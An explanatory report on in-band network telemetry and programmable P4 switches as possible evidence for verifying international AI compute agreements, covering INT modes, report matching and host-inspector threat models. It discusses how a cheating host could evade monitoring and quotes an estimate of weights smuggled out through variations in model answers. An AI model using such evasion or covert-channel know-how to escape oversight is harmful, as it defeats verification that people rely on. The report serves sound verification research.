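# In-band network telemetry and programmable switches for verifying agreements on AI computing

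## What does a network switch in an AI cluster see, and why would an inspector want it?

A network switch receives packets of data on one port and sends them out on another. In a data center for artificial intelligence (AI), switches connect thousands of specialized chips so that the chips can train or run one model together. While a switch forwards a packet, it can also record when the packet arrived, how long it waited and which port it left by. In-band network telemetry (INT) collects these records from the switches along a packet's route, and network engineers use it to find congestion and faults.

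AI networks also interest people who work on arms control. Researchers are studying how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI, such as a cap on the size of training runs. A large training run normally needs heavy, regular traffic between chips, and much of it passes through switches. Whether the switches' measurements could serve as evidence depends first on what a switch handles.

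### Which network the switch belongs to

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* divides a data center's traffic into two kinds. "North-south" traffic runs between the building and the outside world, and includes users' requests, the model's answers and administrators' logins. "East-west" traffic stays inside. Some of it goes to and from storage, when servers load training data or save a copy of a half-trained model, and the rest passes between AI chips. Some operators use separate switches for outside, storage and chip-to-chip traffic, while others let outside and storage traffic share switches.

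Chip-to-chip traffic uses two networks. The scale-up network joins the chips within a rack or pod over very fast, short links, often copper; NVIDIA's NVLink is the best-known example. The scale-out network joins servers or racks over longer, slower links and runs on Ethernet or InfiniBand. Telemetry from scale-out switches misses any traffic that stays inside the scale-up network. A single pod can hold more than 9,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips), and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without crossing the scale-out network.

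### One packet, from chip to chip

A training job may run on several thousand chips, with each group of chips holding a copy of the same model and working on its own share of the data. The copies have to match after every step, so the chips add up their gradients, the numbers that indicate how each weight in the model should change. Engineers call this kind of joint exchange a collective. This one is an all-reduce, in which every participant contributes a list of numbers and ends up with the sum. The software cuts the lists into pieces and passes the pieces between chips.

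One such piece has to travel from chip A to chip B, in another rack. A's network card reads it directly from A's memory and cuts it into packets of up to about 4,000 bytes. The card puts headers in front of each packet, giving the addresses of the two network cards, a connection number and a sequence number. The cards use a protocol called RoCE, which lets them write directly into remote memory over Ethernet, so the main processors at either end do not have to copy the data.

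The packet first reaches a leaf switch, which connects nearby servers to the network. The switch reads the headers, looks up the destination in a table and typically finds several equally good output ports, each leading to a different spine switch in the tier above. It picks one by a fixed calculation on the header fields or by preferring a less busy port. If other packets are already waiting for that port, the packet joins the queue. The spine switch repeats the procedure and sends the packet down to the leaf switch that serves B. B's network card checks the sequence number and writes the contents into B's memory.

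At 400 gigabits per second, a port can receive a full-sized packet about every 80 nanoseconds, and a large switch has dozens of ports. Ordinary software cannot keep up, so hardware circuits in the switch chip, called the data plane, forward the packets. The control plane is slower software that works out the routes, fills the data plane's tables and changes its settings.

In most switches, the manufacturer fixes what the data plane can do, but the owner of a programmable switch can load a program that defines it. These programs are commonly written in P4, a language for specifying how the data plane reads, matches and changes packets. In *VeriLucid*, Sonchack, Zave and Rexford (2026) cite a defense against denial-of-service attacks that scaled 100 times better once it moved from an end host to a programmable switch. They add that such programs are difficult to write and to get right.

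The table lists what the switch handles on the way from A to B, and what an outsider could learn from a record of each item.

| Item | What the switch does with it | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | Reads them to choose an output port | Which network cards exchange data |
| Packet length | Uses it to count and schedule traffic | How much data they exchange |
| Input and output ports | Moves the packet from one to the other | The packet's route through this switch |
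| Queue | Holds the packet until the port is free | Queue occupancy: how much traffic was waiting |
| Clock | Marks arrival and departure | Hop latency (the time spent in this switch) and the rhythm of the traffic |
| Payload | Passes it on unread | Nothing about its meaning |

The last row sets the limit on everything else. The payload holds the gradients, and an ordinary Ethernet switch forwards them without interpreting them; random numbers of the same length would get the same treatment. (Some InfiniBand and NVLink switches do add up the numbers of a collective on the way, to save traffic, but they do so as arithmetic for the chips and not as a check on the job.)

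Operators kept similar records long before switches were programmable. According to UC Santa Barbara's *L16 lecture notes*, NetFlow (1996) summarized traffic for billing and capacity planning because full packet capture cost too much. It kept one record per connection, with addresses, byte count, packet count and duration. sFlow (2001) sampled packets instead, because links had become too fast for a switch to process every packet.

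Network cards also produce telemetry. In NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet system for AI clusters, card telemetry may give the number of packets that the cards marked for adaptive routing, while switch telemetry may give the routing decisions that followed. An investigator who wants to know where a packet went therefore needs the switch telemetry.

### The host and the inspector

Verification proposals involve a host, which owns and operates the data center, and an inspector, which checks whether the host complies with the agreement. The literature often calls them the Prover and the Verifier. The host declares what it has used its chips for, and the inspector tries to establish that the declaration is true and complete.

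Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this into four claims, all about computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months:

- The declared computations ran as the host described them.
- The models, data and code in the declaration have the properties that the rules require.
- The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody is hiding further data centers or large collections of chips.

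Switch records are mainly useful for checking the third claim. Suppose a host declares that 4,000 chips spent a week answering chatbot users, but the switches recorded those chips exchanging equal amounts of data, in step, every few seconds. The host would need to explain the mismatch. The records could also support the first claim, if the traffic fits the declared job. They are of little use for the second, which concerns content that the switch does not interpret, and they provide no information about buildings the inspector does not know about.

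The inspector must do this without learning the host's secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the host is a government acting together with all its companies, and that it would cheat if it could do so unnoticed. It also assumes that the inspector is a rival government that would steal model weights, code and training data if the inspection made that possible.

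The only assumption in the inspector's favor is that a cheating host wants to stay covert. Checks deter such a host if *p* × *C* exceeds *G*, where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the host's loss if caught and *G* its expected gain from cheating. Random checks can therefore be enough, provided that a mismatch indicates cheating. Cankaya stresses that a malfunction can also cause a mismatch, and a host that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear.

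Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualize the GPUs. This gives inspectors a reason to look beyond the chip, the most obvious source of evidence, to things they can measure from outside it.

Electric power is another signal that may reveal AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector on simulated power readings for a whole facility. When the host did not try to hide training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, from two meter readings a second. Of eight hiding strategies, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step evaded it. A full day of observation still caught at least 87% of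 those runs, and in small-scale training the strategy required 93 to 267% more computation for the same result.

Network telemetry plausibly gives an inspector more information than a facility's power meter does. The meter yields a single curve, while switch records could show which chips exchanged data, how much and when. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using signals such as power, network bandwidth and chip utilization identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against workloads built to deceive them.

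The meter's one large advantage, though, is that the inspector can own it, whereas the host owns the switch and the control plane that configures it.

### What the proposals do with the network

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier surveys of the field, describes ten methods, none of which examines network traffic. They include satellite imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, data center inspections and chips that report unauthorized use. The survey mentions networking only as something an agreement might cap.

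Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, turn such a cap into a verification method. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text going in and out of a chatbot, but not the gradients the group would need to exchange in a larger training run. The inspector needs physical access and continued monitoring, but never has to read the host's code.

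Figures from Cankaya suggest why training and serving a model are so easy to tell apart. A unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity would send out roughly 0.8 gigabits per second, while its scale-out links could carry about 200,000. Training that needs less communication would be harder to distinguish from serving, and Scher and Thiergart count advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

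Baker and colleagues want to find out what the chips did, whereas a cap limits what they can do together. One of their six "layers" of verification consists of network taps, separate devices that log a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Computers that both sides have secured would then re-run sampled pieces of the computation to check whether the log matches the declared code.

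Taps on individual chips would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary links such as NVLink. Taps on network cards, InfiniBand links or switches would handle roughly 100 gigabytes per second and work with more open specifications, but they would capture less of what the chips do. Even at the lower rate, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The larger gap is in the analysis. Baker and colleagues describe showing from the logged data that a cluster ran only the declared code as an unsolved problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" with direct access to the AI chip's data path.

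In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting verification hardware into the networking equipment to make cryptographic commitments to all traffic. A commitment is a short string computed from data. It does not reveal the data, but it lets the inspector confirm later that the host has produced the same data. The host would supply the original data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and checked, where programs would test it against the rules.

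Harack and colleagues think that verification devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. They are more cautious about this scheme because they see many unanswered questions about its difficulty, cost and timing at scale, and they list the design of the commitment hardware as a research priority.

The most detailed design so far covers only traffic entering or leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that all this traffic must pass through. The gateway strips hidden messages out of packet headers and timing, computes hashes (the short strings described earlier) of the contents, and sends the inspector only the hashes. The inspector can later demand the data behind any hash.

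If a fraction *f* of the host's records is false, *k* random demands expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 demands have a 96% chance of exposing at least one, regardless of total traffic.

The gateway cannot show what happened inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent secret computation, but only keeps the results from being removed, and that some leakage remains. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits per second in small variations in its models' answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They recommend further observation inside the cluster as an added defense and leave its design to later work. Switch telemetry might help provide that observation.

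### A measurement and a copy

The observing devices in these proposals mostly copy traffic or compute hashes of it. A passive optical tap, for instance, splits off part of the light in a fiber and sends it to a separate recorder, so the recorder receives the packets themselves without relying on the host's switch to copy them.

A telemetry report contains numbers that the switch produced about a packet, such as a time, a port and a queue length. Nobody can reconstruct the payload from these numbers, which is an advantage for the host. A tap on the fiber cannot directly read some of them, such as queue length, unless the switch writes them into a packet. But the inspector has to take the numbers from equipment that the host controls, and cannot tell from a number alone whether it is correct.

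Cankaya considers a "Tapswitch", a switch chip that would itself copy traffic, using an extra outlet to send samples from its internal circuits to a monitoring port. It would add no delay to normal traffic, but it would require a new chip and the switch vendor's cooperation.

Cankaya's system overview comes closest to a treaty verification program on a switch when it refers to NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built by reprogramming a Tofino, a programmable switch chip. NetWarden rewrites packets to remove hidden messages, so it is more a filter than a measuring instrument. Cankaya doubts that a treaty could rely on such a switch and expects one to need hardware that is harder to tamper with in the supply chain, such as a purpose-made FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture.

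The preferred taps in the same draft have minimal, non-programmable logic, because such logic gives an attacker almost nothing to exploit and is easier for both sides to verify. This is a serious argument against using programmable switches to verify a treaty, regardless of what they can measure.

Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published proposal for a treaty-controlled switch program or for using INT as treaty evidence. They returned general networking work such as *An Exhaustive Survey on P4 Programmable Data Plane Switches* (2021). Any assessment of the idea therefore has to rely on results from ordinary network engineering, where the people who read the measurements usually also run the switches and have no reason to falsify the data.

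## How does in-band telemetry record a packet's path, delay and queues?

In-band telemetry grew out of two research projects from 2014. *I Know What Your Packet Did Last Hop* described a system in which each switch sent a short "postcard" about each packet to a server, which assembled the postcards into a history of the packet's path. In *Millions of Little Minions*, the sending server instead put a program of a few instructions in the packet, and every switch on the route ran the program and left the results in the packet.

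P4.org, the group behind the P4 language, released the first INT specification in September 2015. INT kept the instructions inside the packet but replaced the program with a row of bits, each of which specifies one measurement to take. A chip can process these bits more easily than it can run a program. Version 2.1, the P4.org Applications Working Group's *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* (2020), also covers reports that switches send directly to a collector, as the postcards did.

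### Source, transit and sink

INT gives the devices on a packet's route three roles. The source inserts an INT header into the packet, and transit switches add their measurements after that header. The sink removes everything INT added, so the receiving software gets the original packet. The sink can also send the measurements to a collector in a telemetry report. Both switches and network cards can fill these roles. A leaf switch may be the source for packets leaving its servers and the sink for packets arriving at them. The specification treats all these devices as trusted, which is reasonable when one company runs the whole network.

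The source selects packets to measure using a watchlist, a table in its data plane. Each entry lists header fields and the values to match, such as the addresses of two network cards, and the measurements to request. Packets with the same values in the chosen fields form a flow. The control plane fills the watchlist, so whoever runs the control plane decides what INT measures. If a host left two network cards off the list, INT would not record the traffic between them.

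When a packet matches, the source adds 16 bytes. Four of them form a "shim", which gives the type and length of the INT data. The other 12 contain the instruction bitmap (the checklist), the amount of data each switch should add, and the remaining-hop count, which limits how many devices may add data. Each transit switch then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the remaining-hop count. If the count is zero, the switch sets a warning flag and adds nothing.
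2. It reads the bitmap and gathers the measurements.
3. It checks whether the longer packet would still fit the outgoing link. If not, the switch either sets another flag and adds nothing, or sends the measurements collected so far to the collector and removes them from the packet.
4. It puts its own measurements at the front of the list and lowers the count by one.

The count stops a packet caught in a forwarding loop from growing indefinitely. A switch that cannot supply a requested value fills the space with binary ones. Each switch therefore adds either nothing or the same number of bytes as the others, so the collector can split the list into records of equal length, starting with the last switch on the route.

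A switch that does not support INT forwards the packet without adding a record. The P4.org working group outlines a way to detect this. Every router lowers the time-to-live counter in a packet's IP header by one, so the sink could compare the drop in that counter with the drop in the remaining-hop count. If the time-to-live counter fell by three and the remaining-hop count by two, one device added no record. The source would have to send the starting values in an additional header, and version 2.1 leaves the format of that header to a later revision.

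Under these rules, a record can be missing for innocent reasons. The hop count may have run out, the packet may already have been too long, or the switch may not support the instruction. The flag for an overlong packet does not identify the switch that set it. An inspector who finds gaps in the records would first have to rule out these causes.

### What a switch can record

The bitmap has 16 bits, and version 2.1 assigns ten of them.

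| Bit | Measurement | Bytes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Node | 4 | The identification number that the operator gave the switch |
| 1 | Ports | 4 | Input and output port, usually the physical ones |
| 2 | Hop latency | 4 | Time the packet spent in the switch |
| 3 | Queue | 4 | Queue number (1 byte) and queue occupancy (3 bytes) |
| 4 | Arrival time | 8 | Reading of the switch's own clock |
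| 5 | Departure time | 8 | Reading of the same clock |
| 6 | Logical ports | 8 | For example, the tunnel or group of ports that the packet used |
| 7 | Link use | 4 | How busy the output link is |
| 8 | Buffer | 4 | Buffer number (1 byte) and occupancy of memory that several queues share (3 bytes) |
| 15 | Checksum complement | 4 | A correction that keeps an existing checksum valid |

Each field has the same size on every device, but the working group leaves the units of timestamps and the precise definitions of hop latency, queue occupancy and buffer occupancy to each device's maker. One switch may count its queue in packets, another in bytes, and a third in cells, the fixed-size blocks into which it divides its memory. Link use depends on how the vendor averages the traffic. The collector has to obtain these definitions separately for each model. An inspector could not directly compare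 a queue occupancy of 1,000 on switches from two vendors, and would probably want to calibrate a sample of each model.

A switch can measure hop latency using only its own clock. But the collector needs timestamps from synchronized clocks to work out how long a packet took between two switches, or whether two groups of chips started sending at the same moment, and INT does not synchronize the clocks.

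An appendix to the specification lists measurements that future versions might support, some of which would be more useful to an inspector than the current set. Running totals of the bytes and packets through a port would show how much data had passed even if the collector received only a few reports, whereas the present link-use figure describes a single moment. A version number for the control plane's settings would show which forwarding tables were in use when a packet went through.

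### One packet through three switches

Suppose a packet with a 4,096-byte payload travels from chip A to chip B through a leaf switch, a spine switch and a second leaf switch. The network cards at the two ends support INT and act as source and sink, but add no measurements. The source requests the node, the ports, the hop latency and the queue, so it sets only the first four bits of the bitmap. Each of these measurements takes 4 bytes, so each switch adds 16 bytes.

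The sink might find the following records. The values are invented, and the switches here report latency in nanoseconds and queues in bytes.

| Position in the list | Node | Ports (in, out) | Hop latency | Queue occupancy | Total INT data on leaving the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Leaf 27 | 51, 6 | 900 | 0 | 64 bytes |
| Second | Spine 4 | 12, 27 | 6,100 | 260,000 | 48 bytes |
| Third | Leaf 12 | 3, 49 | 900 | 0 | 32 bytes |

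The collector reads the entries from the bottom up, and they show that the packet went through leaf 12, spine 4 and leaf 27, with most of the delay at the spine. A 400-gigabit link needs 5.2 microseconds to send the 260,000 bytes in the spine's queue, so the queue explains most of the 6.1 microseconds the packet spent at that switch.

The packet has grown by 64 bytes, or about 1.6% of its payload. In general, if *n* switches each add *m* measurements of 4 bytes, the growth is

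16 + 4 × *m* × *n* bytes.

An 8-byte measurement counts twice in *m*. With bits 0 to 8 all set, each switch would add 48 bytes and the packet would grow by 160 bytes, or 3.9%. The percentage is much higher for small packets. A RoCE acknowledgment is a little over 60 bytes long, so even the four measurements in the example would roughly double its size.

If leaf 27 were the sink instead of B's network card, it could put its own measurements straight into the telemetry report. The packet would then never carry more than 48 bytes of INT data, and B's card would not need to support INT.

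### In the packet or straight to the collector

The example uses INT-MD, the original form of INT, in which the packet carries both the instructions and the data. In INT-MX the packet carries only the instructions, and every switch sends its measurements directly to the collector. In INT-XD the packet carries nothing extra, and each switch reports on the packets that match its own watchlist.

| Mode | Growth of the example packet | Reports for the packet | Work for the collector |
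|---|---|---|---|
| INT-MD | 64 bytes | One, from the sink | Cut the list into records |
| INT-MX | 16 bytes | One from each switch | Match the three reports |
| INT-XD | None | One from each switch | Match the three reports, without a mark in the packet to help |

INT-MD data is the simplest for the collector to process, because all of a packet's measurements arrive together and in order. But the packet carries those measurements through every later switch, so they are lost if one of those switches drops it. With INT-MX and INT-XD, the earlier switches have already sent their reports when the packet is dropped.

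With INT-MX, the source selects a packet and its instructions make every switch report on that packet. With INT-XD, each switch selects packets independently, so the operator has to keep all the watchlists consistent. If the switches report on only a sample of the matching packets, they also need a common sampling rule, such as a calculation on header fields that gives the same result at every switch. Otherwise, the collector may get reports about different packets from leaf 12 and spine 4.

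A source can also apply INT to a copy or a specially made probe packet instead of the real packet. The sink then discards the copy or probe. This works with all three modes, but it adds traffic, and the measurements describe the copy or probe, whose path, delay and queues may differ from the real packet's.

INT-XD looks like the best starting point for an inspector. It leaves the host's packets unchanged, so an error in the telemetry program is less likely to damage a training run. The packets also carry no measurements that a later switch could rewrite. However, INT-XD produces more reports, which the collector must match.

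### Matching the reports

The same group's *Telemetry Report Format Specification* (2020) defines the messages that switches send to the collector. A report normally contains the measurements and a copy of the start of the packet, including its headers. Reports have no standard field for identifying the flow, so the collector works it out from the copied headers. Whoever builds the collector decides how to match reports from different switches.

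For RoCE traffic, the addresses, connection number and sequence number should be enough to identify a packet, provided the copy is long enough to include them all. The sequence number has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million values. At 400 gigabits per second, one busy connection sending full-sized packets would use them all in about 1.4 seconds and start again from zero, so the collector also needs timestamps to distinguish packets with the same number. A network card resends a lost packet with the same sequence number, so the collector has to avoid merging the records of the two transmissions.

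Next, the collector has to put the reports in the order of the route. If every switch forwards by IP address, the collector can use the copied time-to-live counter, which falls by one at each switch. It can also combine the port numbers with a map of the cabling. In INT-MX, the source can make matching easier by writing a flow number and a sequence number into the INT header, and the switches copy both numbers into their reports.

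Reports can get lost on the way to the collector because they travel over UDP, which does not resend lost packets. Each reporting device numbers the reports it sends to a given collector, so a gap in the numbers shows that a report was lost. The numbering does not reveal packets for which the switch never generated a report.

*Telemetry Report Format Specification* allows a switch to report only significant events, such as a flow moving to a new path or a jump in latency, and vendors decide what counts as significant. This filter suits an engineer looking for faults, but it would serve an inspector badly because a training run that sent steady traffic over the same paths for a week might trigger hardly any reports. The inspector would need the switch to report packets at a known rate, whether or not anything unusual happens.

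Switches can also report directly on dropped packets and on the traffic in a congested queue, even when the network otherwise uses INT-MD. Reports about a congested queue cover both the flows that cause the congestion and the flows affected by it.

### What inserted data can disturb

Every link has a maximum packet size, and switches may not split a packet to make room for telemetry. The P4.org working group advises operators to raise the limit on links inside the INT network by the number of bytes that INT could add. The limit should seldom be a problem for RoCE, whose payloads are at most 4,096 bytes, because data center operators commonly allow packets of about 9,000 bytes. Some packet formats impose a tighter limit. In Geneve, a format for carrying one packet inside another, the INT header and measurements together must fit into 124 bytes, which leaves room for seven switches at 16 bytes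 each.

Inserting an INT header can also change the packet's route. Switches need a mark to recognize INT packets, and one option is to replace the UDP destination port, the header number that normally identifies the receiving application. Many switches also use that number to choose among equally good paths, so the working group warns that packets with INT headers are likely to take a different path than they otherwise would.

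This means the measured packets may not be representative of the flow. If the source marks only some of a connection's packets, the marked and unmarked packets may also arrive out of order, and many RoCE network cards treat a packet that arrives early as a sign of loss and request the data again. Reordering matters less in networks that use packet spraying, where the packets of one transfer take many paths and the cards must already handle out-of-order packets.

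The alternative marks also have drawbacks. The source can set a bit or value in the IP header field that assigns traffic to priority classes. This keeps the port number intact, but RoCE networks often use the same field to give RoCE traffic its own queue, so the operator must make sure marked packets still enter that queue. The source can also insert a fixed 64-bit pattern after the UDP header, but ordinary data has a small chance of containing the same pattern.

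RoCE's integrity check adds a further complication. The sending network card computes a 4-byte value, the invariant CRC, and puts it at the end of the packet. The receiving card repeats the computation and discards the packet if the results differ. The check covers the payload and the header fields that should stay the same along the whole route, including the packet's length and UDP destination port. It leaves out fields that switches routinely change, such as the time-to-live counter and the priority field.

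An INT header changes the length and, with the first kind of mark, the port. A receiving card that applied the check to the enlarged packet would reject it. The sink must therefore remove all the INT data and restore the original length and port before the check. The sender's value is then correct again, so nobody has to recompute it. If the receiving card is the sink, its hardware must be able to do this before the check. An ordinary card would not even recognize the packet as RoCE if the port had changed.

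Recomputing the check value at each switch after it adds its data would be difficult, because the computation covers the entire payload and the programmable part of a switch chip usually handles only the headers. It would also hide any earlier damage to the packet, because the new value would match the damaged contents. The UDP checksum causes less trouble because RoCE senders commonly set it to zero, meaning "unused", and INT devices must then leave it at zero.

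INT-MX also inserts a header, so it raises the same problems with routes and integrity checks, although its packets grow less than INT-MD's. INT-XD avoids these problems because it inserts no header. This matters to a host because a sink that fails to remove an INT-MD or INT-MX header can interrupt the training traffic, whereas a fault in INT-XD reporting would mainly cause the collector to miss some reports.

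### HPCC: telemetry that controls the traffic

Some networks use in-band measurements to adjust traffic within microseconds. The best-known design is HPCC (High Precision Congestion Control), which researchers at Alibaba and several universities presented in 2019 for RoCE networks. Each switch adds an 8-byte record to a data packet, containing its link's capacity, the queue length, a timestamp and a running count of bytes sent. The receiver copies these records into its acknowledgment, and the sender uses them to decide how much data it may have in transit.

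For each link on the route, the sender estimates

*U* = *q* / (*B* × *T*) + *r* / *B*,

where *q* is the queue length, *B* the link's capacity, *T* the round-trip time in an empty network and *r* the rate at which the link is sending. It takes the highest *U* on the route and aims for 0.95, so that links stay nearly full while queues stay nearly empty. If *U* is too high, the sender multiplies the amount of data it allows in transit by 0.95/*U* and adds a small constant.

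The spine switch in the earlier example had 260,000 bytes waiting for a 400-gigabit link. With a round-trip time of 10 microseconds, *B* × *T* is 500,000 bytes. If the link is sending at full speed, *U* is 0.52 + 1 = 1.52, and the sender cuts its data in transit to about 63% of the previous amount.

HPCC was built with programmable network cards and switches that were already on the market, so carrying telemetry inside RoCE traffic is feasible if the operator controls both ends. The host also benefits from correct measurements, since false queue lengths would slow its own transfers or cause congestion. However, an inspector could learn little about routes from HPCC's records, which describe how busy each link is but combine the switches' identities into one short value that lets the sender notice a change of path.

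### IOAM, Inband Flow Analyzer and Path Tracing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has its own version of in-band telemetry, called IOAM. *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines an 8-byte header and a list of measurements that closely resembles INT's. As with INT, requesting the node, ports, delay and queue adds 16 bytes per switch, so the example packet would grow by 56 bytes, plus any bytes added by the surrounding format.

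IOAM offers two ways to store the list. In the incremental form, each switch makes room for its own data, as in INT-MD. In the pre-allocated form, the first device reserves space for the whole route, so the packet has its full length from the start, and later devices fill in their slots. This form is often easier for switches that run in software.

IOAM, as specified by Brockners and colleagues, defines some details that INT leaves to vendors. It measures the delay inside a switch in nanoseconds, and its node field includes the current time-to-live value, so the collector can tell where a switch on the route recorded nothing. Queue and buffer figures still depend on the device. Like INT, IOAM makes packets longer, so operators have to allow for the extra length, and a network that balances its load by packet length may treat them differently.

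*In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM) Direct Exporting* (Song, Gafni and colleagues, 2022) adds an instruction header for measurements that go straight to a collector. An early draft of this method inspired INT-MX, which works in much the same way. The header takes 8 bytes, or 16 with an optional flow number and sequence number for matching reports. Both IOAM documents are Proposed Standards, the first of the IETF's two levels of internet standard.

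One marked packet can trigger a report from every switch it passes, so Song and colleagues recommend limiting marked packets to less than 1% of a link's capacity when the size of the network is unknown. They recommend the same limit for the reports each device sends, although an operator with a separate telemetry network may lift it. A device may count the reports that the limit stops it from sending, and an inspector could use these counts to tell how many reports were suppressed, if the device reported its counts honestly.

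The security rules for IOAM and INT would need some adaptation for a treaty. An IOAM device must send its data only to a trusted receiver that the operator has configured in advance and that belongs to the same IOAM network. The P4.org working group likewise tells operators to place sinks at the edges of an INT network so that telemetry does not leak out. Both rules protect the operator from outsiders, including inspectors. The inspector's collector would therefore have to be inside the host's network or receive the reports from a collector there.

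Inband Flow Analyzer (IFA) comes from engineers at Broadcom, a major maker of switch chips, and several other companies. It also collects each switch's record inside the packet, and identifies its packets by a protocol number in the IP header. The P4.org working group likens it to INT-MD applied to copied or probe packets. IFA has not become an IETF standard. In July 2026 its latest cited version was still an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless updated.

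Path Tracing is designed for much smaller records. It can trace 14 hops with a 40-byte header, according to *Path Tracing in SRv6 networks* (Filsfils, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2026). As an earlier version by Filsfils and colleagues (2023) explains, each intermediate router adds an output port number of 8 or 12 bits, a 4-bit figure for the load on that port and an 8-bit piece of a timestamp. With a 12-bit port number, each record takes 3 bytes. Twelve such records and 4 bytes of header make 40 bytes, and the first and last devices, which store their data separately, bring the total to 14 hops.

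The small size limits precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels of load, and an 8-bit timestamp soon repeats, so the operator has to choose which part of the full timestamp to keep for each type of link. All routers must have synchronized clocks. Port numbers can repeat across the network as long as the collector can still work out the route from their sequence.

Path Tracing is also an Internet-Draft, and the current version expires in January 2027. Filsfils and colleagues define it only for probe packets, leaving ordinary traffic out of scope. An inspector could use it to check the host's map of the network and see roughly how busy the links are. But to learn which chips were exchanging the data, the inspector would need records of the host's own packets.

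## Can an inspector's program be put on the switches that AI clusters use?

INT and similar methods specify a fixed list of measurements. An inspector may want a different measurement, such as a running total of the bytes that two groups of chips exchange, and may also want to read the code that produces the numbers. For either, the inspector needs a switch whose data plane accepts new programs. The best-documented chip of this kind is Tofino, which runs the NetWarden filter. Intel no longer makes it, but it shows what a program on a switch can do.

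### How a programmable switch handles a packet

Gurevich and Fingerhut (2021), in *P416 Programming for Intel® Tofino™ using Intel P4 Studio™*, describe a packet's route through the chip:

1. The parser reads the headers in order. The Ethernet header indicates that an IP header follows, the IP header indicates UDP, and so on. The parser copies the fields that the program needs, and the chip adds the input port and the arrival time in nanoseconds.
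2. The fields pass through a row of match-action stages, 12 on Tofino and 20 on Tofino 2. Each stage has memory for tables and some simple arithmetic units.
3. Some of the stage memory holds counters and registers, which keep their values from one packet to the next. The program can add to a counter, and can both read and write a register.
4. The packet waits in a queue. The program chooses the queue, but the queueing hardware itself is fixed.
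5. On the output side, the packet goes through another parser and more match-action processing. Here the program can read how long the queue was when the packet joined it and when it left, which is where INT's queue figures come from.
6. The deparser puts the headers, changed or unchanged, back in front of the payload.

A match-action lookup, as *XASM* (Ruffy and Gurevich, 2025) describes it, is a small operation. The program first builds a key from header fields, such as the destination address. If the table has an entry for that key, the entry supplies an action and its data, such as "send" and "port 12". If not, the chip carries out a default action.

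The stages work like an assembly line, each handling a different packet at the same moment. A switch with 32 ports at 400 gigabits per second may have to accept a full-sized packet every 2.5 nanoseconds, and smaller packets arrive even faster. No packet can delay the ones behind it, so a program has to consist of a few short steps.

### A small monitoring program

The following program would count RoCE traffic between groups of network cards:

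```
when a packet arrives:
    read the Ethernet, IP and UDP headers
    if the UDP destination port is 4791 (RoCE)
       and the packet came directly from a server:
        s = group of the source address        (0 if unlisted)
        d = group of the destination address   (0 if unlisted)
        add the packet's length to bytes[s, d]
        add 1 to packets[s, d]
    forward the packet as usual

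once a second:
    for every pair (s, d):
        send s, d, bytes[s, d], packets[s, d]
        and the time to the collector
```

The groups might be 63 sets of cards that the host has declared for separate jobs. Group 0 contains every card missing from the host's list. An INT watchlist would skip such a card, but this program counts its traffic as bytes that belong to no declared job. Counting only packets that arrive from a server prevents double counting. For example, a packet from chip A to chip B in another rack crosses three switches, but only A's leaf switch receives it from a server.

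Groups also save memory. Counting each pair among 1,000 cards separately would take a million counters. With 64 groups, the monitoring program has only 4,096 pairs, which fill 64 kilobytes at 8 bytes for each byte count and 8 for each packet count. Gurevich and Fingerhut's sample code includes a counter array with 16,384 entries, four times as many, and an address table with room for 131,072. Sridharan (2025), in *Cisco Silicon One*, describes the same saving for access rules. Letting 1,000 address ranges communicate only with one another would take about a million rules without groups, but 1,000 group entries and two rules with them.

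These steps suit a pipeline because the parser handles the headers, one stage can look up both groups, and a later stage adds to the counters. Each group number has six bits, so the chip finds the right counter by joining the two numbers end to end, without multiplying. The program would probably need only two or three stages.

The export is the only part that does not run on passing packets. It is simplest for the control plane to read the counters every second. A 64-bit byte counter would take more than four months to overflow even if one pair used the whole capacity of a 12.8-terabit switch, so nobody has to reset it. If a report is lost, only some detail is lost with it, because the next report contains the full total.

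Alternatively, the chip can produce the reports itself. Tofino has a packet generator that can emit a batch of numbered packets on a timer. The program could use each packet's number to pick a pair, copy that pair's totals into the packet and send it to the collector. The totals would have to be in registers, since the pipeline cannot read an ordinary counter. The control plane's software would not handle the totals, though it would still set up the generator.

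### From source code to a running switch

Tofino's compiler turns P4 source into three files. The file tofino.bin contains the chip's configuration, context.json records where the compiler placed each table, and bfrt.json lists the tables, keys and actions for the control plane. A driver on the switch's processor then loads the program onto the chip, and the operator can trigger this from another machine. The control plane adds ordinary table entries later.

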